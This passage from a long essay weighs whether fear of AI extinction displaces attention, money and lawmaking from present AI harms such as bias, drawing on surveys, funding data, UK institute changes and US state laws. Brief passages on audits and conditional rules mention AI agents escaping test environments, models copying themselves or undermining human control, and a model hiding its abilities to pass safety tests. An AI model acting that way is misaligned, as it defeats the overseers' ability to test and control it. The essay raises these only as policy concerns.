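Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group in their experiment read, whereas editors normally make that choice. If a newspaper drops a story about wrongful arrests to make room for one about superintelligence, its readers may never learn about the arrests. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing can't detect this loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against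 distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Ratings also don't force people to choose between worries. A participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, but a voter who writes one letter to a politician has to pick a subject.

Study 3 found no fall for impact, but it could have missed a small one. A calculation from the published figures gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This rules out a large average drop in the short run, at least among people like those in the study. The result also doesn't show whether there is an effect in the other direction, with news about biased software making people less afraid of superintelligence.

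The article's title is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Worry and attention are different

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change since the 1990s. The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more afraid of one threat makes them less afraid of others. Ekinci and Van Lange contrast it with affect generalization, the hypothesis that worry about one issue spreads to others. In Alexander's terms, worries are substitutes if the pool is finite and complements if worry spreads.

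Early studies gave some support to the idea of a finite pool of worry. The review *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites studies from Britain and the United States in which the 2008 economic crisis seemed to reduce concern about the climate. COVID-19 was later a much larger test, and the results depended heavily on whether researchers measured attention or worry.

In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh measured attention to climate change on Twitter. They found that people tweeted less about it when COVID cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter every day. The climate tweets that people did post also contained less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But that headline overstates the finding,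 because people who stop tweeting about the climate may be just as worried about it as before.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family," fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

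Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. An earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. Few people would connect terrorism with a virus, so worry can apparently hold steady even when two threats are largely unrelated.

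Not every study agrees. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message about the climate also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. Policy support is closer to what campaigners want than worry is, but none of Hoes and Gilardi's three ratings measures it. Studies of climate concern during the pandemic found a small drop in Norway but a rise across several European countries. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls the evidence mixed and adds that people under pressure may deliberately give a slow-moving danger lower priority. They could do that without worrying less about it.

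Part of the distraction argument about AI could still hold, because the mechanism that Richards and colleagues proposed depends on attention, not worry. People could remain just as worried about wrongful arrests while reading and talking about them less.

But the comparison with the pandemic probably exaggerates the danger. COVID-19 shut schools and offices, and British tweets mentioned it more than twenty times as often as they mentioned the climate. News about superintelligence has never dominated people's lives as much. It may also lead some readers to other stories about AI, whereas news about the pandemic gave people little reason to read about the climate.

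Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, which would explain why the pandemic displaced it less than the recession had. Many people's worries about AI are only a few years old, so they may be easier to displace.

### Do the same people hold both worries?

Polls can show whether people's worries occur together, though not what causes them. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2026 about the effects of technology in general, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 84% were concerned about misinformation. Since at most 16% were unconcerned about misinformation, at least 25% of Americans had both worries, or about 60% of those concerned about extinction.

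Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a smaller survey specifically about AI, in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns, from deepfakes and lost jobs to superintelligence. People who were more worried about one concern tended to be more worried about each of the others. The average correlation between concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor, which the report interprets as overall concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers.

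*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found a similar connection in a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. According to its statistical model, 56% of those who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed about misinformation.

The two kinds of worry have also sometimes risen together. YouGov (2025) reported that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% to 43%, and the share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. These changes are small for polls with a margin of error of about four points. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%.

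Over a longer period the worries look less connected. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end humanity. That share then fell by nine points before rising again in 2025. General concern about AI hardly changed in those years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. If fear of extinction had been reducing other worries, they should have grown when it fell, although Pew's question may be too broad to detect this.

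### Why correlation does not settle the question

People who have one worry usually have the other. This pattern could appear across a population even if each person's pool of worry were strictly limited, so it doesn't prove that the worries are complements.

Suppose Anna is anxious and has 12 units of worry, while Ben is calm and has four. At first, each divides their worry equally between extinction and present harms, so Anna has six units for each and Ben has two. Alarming news about superintelligence then moves Anna to eight units for extinction and four for present harms, and Ben to three and one. Both now worry less about present harms, but a pollster would find a positive correlation between the two worries before and after the news, because Anna worries more than Ben about both subjects.

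A general dislike of AI could also produce both worries without either affecting the other. In the German survey, 64% of those who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. A habit of giving high or low answers to every question would also make the two worries correlate. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) warns that averages conceal groups who combine their concerns in different ways. A small group that cared only about extinction, for example, would barely change an average correlation.

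Poll wording adds another difficulty. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* noted that YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race is ambiguous, because some people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is and others based on how terrible it would be.

Following the same people over time, as Evensen and colleagues did for climate change, avoids many of these problems. A survey that questioned the same people about AI before and after September 2026, when Coxon's warning was widely reported, would be a much better test than another correlation. For now, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best evidence about AI, because they changed what people read instead of only measuring what they believed.

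### Believing in a danger without giving it priority

People can also think that extinction is likely without treating AI as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People who expected extinction were only slightly more likely than everyone else to name AI as a top issue (about 7% compared with about 5%).

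The answer depends on how pollsters ask. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, June 2026). The American poll asked about voters' issues now, and people who can name only two issues will leave out many things they care about.

Most people worry about AI's present harms. In May 2026, three years after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 86% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation from AI, 82% about job losses and 81% about bias. These figures might have been higher if nobody had mentioned extinction, but there was little room for them to be much higher.

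*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. These results show which messages people prefer, but not whether hearing one message weakens the effect of another.

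Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want the public to demand rules against AI's risks, including extinction. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. Soares would object that this is dishonest if the campaigners really fear extinction. But if they took the advice, their fear of superintelligence would lead them to publicize present harms more.

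## Does it shift money, law and official time?

Survey experiments suggest that people can become more afraid of superintelligence without becoming less afraid of deepfakes. Budgets and legislative calendars are harder to expand than worry, so concern about superintelligence could still reduce the money and official time spent on addressing present harms.

Even if we know a budget is fixed, we may not know which work loses funding. Money spent on controlling superintelligence might otherwise have paid for an audit of police software or for mosquito nets. The distraction argument works for money only if that money would often have gone to work on present AI harms, such as the audit.

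### Where the money would go otherwise

In the Astral Codex Ten post that compared worries to substitutes and complements, Alexander considered whether donors would move money from superintelligence to algorithmic bias. In 2021 the money for superintelligence came from groups like the Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and from people like Elon Musk. If the fund gave up on AI, Alexander expected it to spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he jokingly suggested that Musk might turn to a giant engineering project. He thought critics pictured a general "Center for AI" that one good newspaper article could persuade to drop superintelligence and pay for work on algorithmic bias.

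By the same reasoning, anyone who wants more money for a present harm should approach donors who already care about something similar. Alexander suggested that Acemoglu might have more luck diverting money from programs for people who lose their jobs to disability. He didn't expect Acemoglu to try, because nobody regards those programs as worthless.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, which partly tests Alexander's prediction. *Closing the LTFF* says its managers thought donors had trusted them to use the money for its original purpose. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that they had about $3.7 million left. They set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor mainly supports AI safety and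 governance, and funds work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. So the money stayed close to its original purpose. But the managers were still worried about AI, so their choice doesn't show what they would do if they stopped worrying.

Large donors' other spending is a better guide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave 86% of its 2025 grants to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In 2026 it added small rounds for climate change and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and also funds global health and farm animal welfare. GiveWell announced that Coefficient had set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends. If Coefficient lost interest in AI, its money would probably help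 children at risk of malaria more than people wrongly refused loans by an algorithm.

Alexander's reasoning is weaker for donors who pay for both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation belongs to a coalition concerned with AI's effects on work, education and democracy. According to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, it also gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to reduce risks from AI. Of that, $150,000 came in 2026 from a program called "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance," which could presumably have spent the money on helping people AI harms now.

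The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could matter much more. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The program responsible for these grants covers the safety of AI models, defenses against biological and cyber threats, and AI's effects on young people, so a grant for one of these may well leave less money for the others. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, and outsiders couldn't check how it had divided the money.

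### What would count as displacement

The clearest evidence of displacement among funders would be a foundation that cut its grants for work on bias and used the money for work on superintelligence. In a government, it would be a minister who moved staff from the first subject to the second. In a legislature, it would be a bill on present harms that had enough support to pass but didn't get a hearing because legislators used the time for a bill on extreme risks.

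Such a record would also need evidence of the cause, like minutes or testimony from the people who decided, because budgets shrink and bills fail for many reasons. Growth on both sides doesn't completely rule out displacement, since work on present harms might otherwise have grown faster. But it counts against the claim that the money or the laws stopped coming.

### The evidence from 2023

An AI governance analyst who was closer to the safety side than the ethics side looked for such effects in late 2023. Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI had jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement.

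The first evidence came from Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, five AI ethics researchers and five organizations in the same field. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher after the alarm than in the months between the launch of ChatGPT and the alarm. That comparison alone is not very informative, because interest in AI of every kind was growing. The analyst therefore used a simple causal model with three assumptions:

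- General interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in each of the 14 topics.
- Interest in extinction may also affect interest in each topic directly.
- Nothing else affects both.

If these assumptions are true, comparing periods with the same general interest in AI isolates the effect of interest in extinction. The analyst measured this effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for a topic usually vary. Only four of the 14 estimates were clearly different from zero:

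| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in extinction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League (Buolamwini's organization) | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

These effects are fairly small. A change of 0.3 would raise interest in a topic from its average level to a level higher than it has about 62% of the time. The result for copyright is also hard to interpret, since people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

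The analyst called this weak evidence because the third assumption is almost certainly false. If a Senate hearing covered both extinction and the work of the Algorithmic Justice League, searches for both would rise together, and the model would treat one as the cause of the other. The method may also miss real effects. According to the same model, a one-unit rise in interest in extinction increased searches even for Yudkowsky by only 0.1.

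Critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the alarm as before it, and Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan each gained a large number around that time. But someone can follow Bender to read arguments about extinction and never learn about wage theft, so follower counts are better evidence that the critics were getting attention than that the harms they care about were getting it.

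Grants bear more directly on the distraction argument. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Grants can take months to approve, so foundations may have decided on some of these before the alarm. The figures still make it unlikely that the alarm caused an immediate funding crisis.

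President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both kinds of risk, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive." Meyer (2025) recounts in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in January 2025. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The new administration wanted less regulation of AI, and its decision to rescind the order was a loss for people worried about extinction as well as those worried about discrimination.

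The best evidence for the critics was the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extreme risks, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* explained that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and that this was "not to minimise" wider risks to society. It noted that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies were already working on those.

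At Bletchley, extreme risks got official time that present harms could have had, and ministers from many countries seldom meet to discuss AI. Their explanation is partly reasonable. An international summit on the environment would also discuss climate change rather than litter, because no country can solve climate change alone. But biased software is an international problem too, because companies sell it across borders.

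### Money since 2023

Spending on AI safety has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to it in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed slightly more in August 2026 than in all of 2025.

Manifund lists 13 funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are estimates, some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another, and a few funders spend part of the total on other subjects. Even so, funding probably tripled in a year.

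Money for present harms has grown too, from a much smaller base. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI coalition, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and they count automated decisions about credit as a security issue. The coalition's first shared grants totaled more than $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, got $500,000 each, and the coalition reserved $10 million for organizations that had yet to apply.

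If spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's funding would come to $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. The comparison is rough because nobody has made a similar list of everyone who funds work on present harms. Universities and public agencies pay for some of that work. The ten foundations may also be counting grants they would have made anyway.

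That ratio shows that superintelligence has attracted more money, but it is weak evidence that the two causes compete for funding, because the two sums come almost entirely from different donors and both have grown. Humanity AI's founders made their largest pledge two years after the 2023 alarm over extinction, so they evidently still considered discrimination important.

Competition for people is more plausible than competition for money. Coefficient reports that it is mainly limited by staff time, not funds, and it encourages the groups it supports to pay more to compete for top talent. A computer scientist who could study either discrimination or loss of control may find that work on loss of control pays much better. DAIR could then lose a researcher even if it kept all its grants. How often this happens is unknown, but a record of where researchers in both fields worked before and after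 2023 would help to show it.

Coefficient also expects a large amount of new philanthropic money. Alexander's argument assumes that donors already have a cause, but many new donors may not have chosen one yet. If advisers who specialize in catastrophic risks reach them first, money that might have gone to work on present harms could go to reducing those risks instead.

### Britain's AI institute drops bias

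The government decision that looks most like displacement came from Britain. In November 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute to study all the risks of advanced AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which would now concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech," according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

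Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented this as no change, telling Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. Meyer points out that the institute had even invited researchers to apply for grants to study such topics.

Kyle also assured members of Parliament that his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was dealing with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. This program paid four teams a total of just over £465,000 and ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The work was useful. All four teams found some bias in the systems they examined. One team gave language models nearly identical CVs under different names and found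 racial and gender bias in how the models ranked them.

The institute's budget was £66 million for 2025/26, with £60 million planned for each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025). The institute could have run a program as large as the Fairness Innovation Challenge every year for less than 1% of its budget, so the government did not have to drop work on bias to save money.

The department had also just broken up its main data ethics unit, which started in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In January 2025, three weeks before the renaming, the department moved the unit's work into the Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, a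 minister's reply to a parliamentary question, maintained that the unit's key areas survived across the department. But no single team was now responsible for them. In July 2026, the government abolished the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026).

### Did fear of superintelligence cause it?

Officials dropped work on a present harm and kept a large budget for extreme risks, so part of the record is consistent with concern about extreme risks displacing work on present harms. But most of the evidence about why officials dropped the work supports other explanations.

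Ministers explained the change in terms of national security, crime and economic growth. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle added that it matched what the public expected of such a body. Some of the institute's new work also dealt with present harms. It set up a team on criminal misuse, whose first subjects included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The government excluded freedom of speech in the same sentence as bias, and fear of superintelligence is no reason to stop studying freedom of speech.

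American politics explains that pairing better. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump, whose administration opposed diversity programs. A few days earlier, both countries had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which called for inclusive AI. This explanation is an inference from timing, since no known document shows a British official giving it as the reason. But critics of the decision saw a similar motive. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) describes a government turning toward defense and national security. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes a similar complaint that the government was moving from "safety" to "national security," and neither critic blamed people who worry about extinction.

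The institute still focuses on AI that escapes human control, although Meyer thought it had stopped. Kyle mentioned risks from "the models themselves" in his letter, and the institute now runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that it shares with AI companies and philanthropists. Fear of superintelligence therefore kept its place when concern about bias lost out, probably because ministers could describe a runaway AI as a security threat but could not easily describe a biased hiring tool that way.

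Fear of superintelligence may still have affected spending indirectly. Without the alarm of 2023, Britain might never have founded the institute, and the money would have been available for something else. But there is no sign that ministers would have spent £66 million a year on studying bias. The alarm probably led to more work on bias, because the institute studied it for a short time.

The government's priorities were much the same in October 2026. After AI models had hacked real organizations during testing, it promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million and the part for security at more than £415 million. The main spending on a social harm was £10 million a year for research on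 jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Bias does not appear among techUK's highlights. People who study bias have good reason to complain about their share, but they are competing for money with work on hacking and economic growth at least as much as with work on superintelligence.

### State laws in America

American states are a better place to look for displacement in lawmaking, because several have recently passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois added independent audits in SB 315. If extreme risks crowd out present harms, legislatures that spent time on these bills should have had less to show on deepfakes, companion chatbots and automated decisions. All three states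 passed laws on such subjects at around the same time:

| State | Law on frontier models | Laws on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (September 2025) | SB 243 on companion chatbots and AB 621 on deepfake pornography (both October 2025) |
| New York | RAISE Act (December 2025) | Safeguards for companion chatbots (May 2025) |
| Illinois | SB 315 (July 2026) | A ban on AI therapy (August 2025) and a law against discrimination by AI in employment (August 2024, in force from January 2026) |

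California's chatbot law, which Governor Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators to respond when users express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. New York's chatbot rules are similar and came seven months before the state's frontier law. Almost every state had passed some law on deepfakes by the end of 2025, including many that have never regulated frontier models.

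Efforts to regulate automated decisions have been less successful. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers, on the same day that he signed the chatbot law. California's law on catastrophic risks does not seem to have displaced SB 7, since both houses of the legislature found time to pass the bill. Newsom objected that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

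Something similar happened in Colorado, which in 2024 passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Technology companies and other businesses complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start date. The opponents wanted less regulation of AI rather than a different kind.

A list of laws is limited evidence because it counts a weak disclosure rule the same as a strict ban and leaves out bills that nobody had time to write. Critics who suspect displacement could instead compare how often bills on automated decisions died without a hearing in states that were debating frontier models and in states that were not. If such bills died more often in the first group, and their sponsors reported that committees had told them to wait, critics would have the evidence they have lacked since 2023.

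## Policies that bind everyone, and the cost of rivalry

People can divide their attention and careers among different worries, so a nurse can leave superintelligence to specialists, but everyone is still subject to the same laws about it. Any decision about pausing AI development, even a decision not to pause, applies to people who disagree with it.

### Rules that serve both concerns

Some rules would help with both present harms and extinction risk, so people can support them without agreeing about which is worse. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that biased software and runaway AI have some of the same causes. They had helped collect signatures for the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and were answering the complaint that the statement distracted from present harms.

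One shared cause is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. Brauner and Chan describe a health system's software that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by the cost of care, and because less had historically been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A superintelligence that pursued a poor substitute for what people want would fail in the same way, on a much larger scale.

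Another shared cause is competition with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles for efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Brauner and Chan expect similar pressure to make organizations give advanced AI more and more control before testing it properly.

Brauner and Chan recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects. Audits are probably the best example of a shared remedy. They have already uncovered bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch AI systems that copy themselves or undermine human control. Companies may accept audits too. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure,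 transparency and outside audits already had support from both large AI developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

But an audit can mean very different things. An auditor needs photographs of many kinds of people to find out whether face recognition works equally well for everyone, and needs hackers to find out whether an AI agent can break out of a test environment. A law that required audits without saying what to look for could leave one of the two groups without the audits it wants.

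Incident reports and liability belong on the same list, although Brauner and Chan did not propose them. A regulator who receives reports of everything from chatbots that harm children to agents that escape can notice patterns that no single company would see. Liability makes companies pay for any kind of damage they do. It works much better for present harms, because someone wrongly arrested by the police can sue, but nobody could sue after extinction. Lawsuits over smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could still make companies more careful with later systems.

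### Rules on which the concerns conflict

Richards and colleagues described a conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who fear losing control of AI have reason to restrict the most powerful ones, because a developer can't recall a copy that somebody has downloaded, but restrictions could reduce transparency and competition.

Someone who cares only about present harms may also want limits on open models, because people can use an open image generator to make deepfake pornography. A rule that covered only the most capable models would let researchers keep studying the rest, but outsiders have the most reason to inspect the most capable ones.

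Secrecy causes a similar problem. An evaluator who learns how a model could help someone break into a power station has good reason not to publish the details, but people can't object to rules or test results they haven't seen. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a framework for developers of frontier models in August 2026 and declined to publish it. The center considers the framework voluntary "in name only." If that is right, outsiders can't check rules that companies in practice have to follow, which should trouble people worried about extinction as much as people worried about discrimination. Auditors with confidential access could help, but the public would then have to trust whoever chose the auditors.

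A pause on training more powerful models wouldn't change the software that police and employers already use, so it might do nothing for someone worried about wrongful arrests. Someone worried about lost jobs might welcome the delay. Supporters of a pause disagree most sharply with people who expect new models to do a great deal of good.

### Fairness to people who disagree

Suppose a one-year pause would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of its current level, but would also delay medicines that would have saved three million lives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would expect the pause to save 160 million lives. Someone who puts it at 0.12% would expect the pause to save about one million, for a net loss of about two million once the delayed medicines are counted. Those percentages match the concerned and skeptical groups' median estimates of the chance of existential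 catastrophe in the 2023 forecasting project. Both people's arithmetic is correct, yet each can accuse the other of sacrificing millions of lives.

A government can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't reverse extinction. This is a good reason to give some extra weight to caution. It isn't decisive, because the death of a patient during an unnecessary pause is also irreversible.

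Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This would protect skeptics from a pause, but reasonable people can also reject the belief that companies can build superintelligence safely. Many people think it matters morally that a government that does nothing isn't creating the danger itself. But the companies are creating it, if it exists, and governments routinely stop people from endangering their neighbors. A factory that stores explosives near houses has to follow safety rules even if its owner believes an accident is impossible.

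The same dispute divides people who agree that the danger is real. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed letting governments block unsafe models and perhaps making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

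Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered that "laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's promise would leave people who think the danger is grave dependent on the judgment of a company that profits from continuing. People who think the danger is negligible would give up the benefits forever under Casar's ban, even if researchers later found a safe method. The ban could also be quite broad, since a summary of the bill defined superintelligence to include systems that merely "match" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

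Conditional rules are fairer to both sides. Suppose a law requires a company to stop if tests show that its model can escape human control. Someone who is sure that no model can do this should expect the law to cost little beyond the price of the tests, while someone who fears it gets some protection. Liability has the same advantage, since a company that expects no accidents should expect to pay no damages. Conditional rules work as a compromise only if the tests are good. A false alarm would burden everyone with a needless pause, and a model that hid its abilities could pass. People who share Soares's fears may also think that a test would detect the danger too late.

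Democracies usually settle such disputes by voting, and people who lose a fair vote still have to obey the law. Voting is a reasonable way to decide whether Americans should have to bear the burdens of a pause. It is a less satisfactory way to decide whether to accept the risk of not pausing, because an American vote against a pause would also impose that risk on billions of people who had no say.

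### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. People with very different worries could sign the statement. Its introduction lists possible reasons for concern, including loss of work, loss of civil liberties, threats to national security and extinction. By late 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō.

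The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the reasons that some of them gave:

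- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wanted adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction.
- Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor, objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for human dignity and wanted AI to serve human rights and justice.
- Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, thought that creating superintelligent machines would be immoral as well as dangerous and unnecessary.

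Acemoglu signed too, four years after the article that Alexander had scolded him for. His signature doesn't show whether he had come to fear extinction. He could have signed because he feared what superintelligence would do to jobs, since the statement lists economic obsolescence among its concerns.

Legal scholars call this kind of consensus an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such an agreement can be stable while the rule is simple, but it becomes harder to maintain when someone has to apply the rule. If scientists proved that they could control a superintelligence, Russell's objection would be much weaker, but Gordon-Levitt's would not, because a perfectly controlled system could still fill children's screens with advertising. The requirement of public support partly covers this case, because people could refuse to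 lift the ban for any reason.

The statement also gives some signatories more of what they want than others. Gordon-Levitt's complaints are mostly about what AI products already do, and a ban on superintelligence would leave those products on sale.

To show public support, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll doesn't show that, because someone can reject the current lack of regulation and still want companies to build superintelligence under stricter rules. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement, although it comes from an organization campaigning for a ban.

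### What a bill can join

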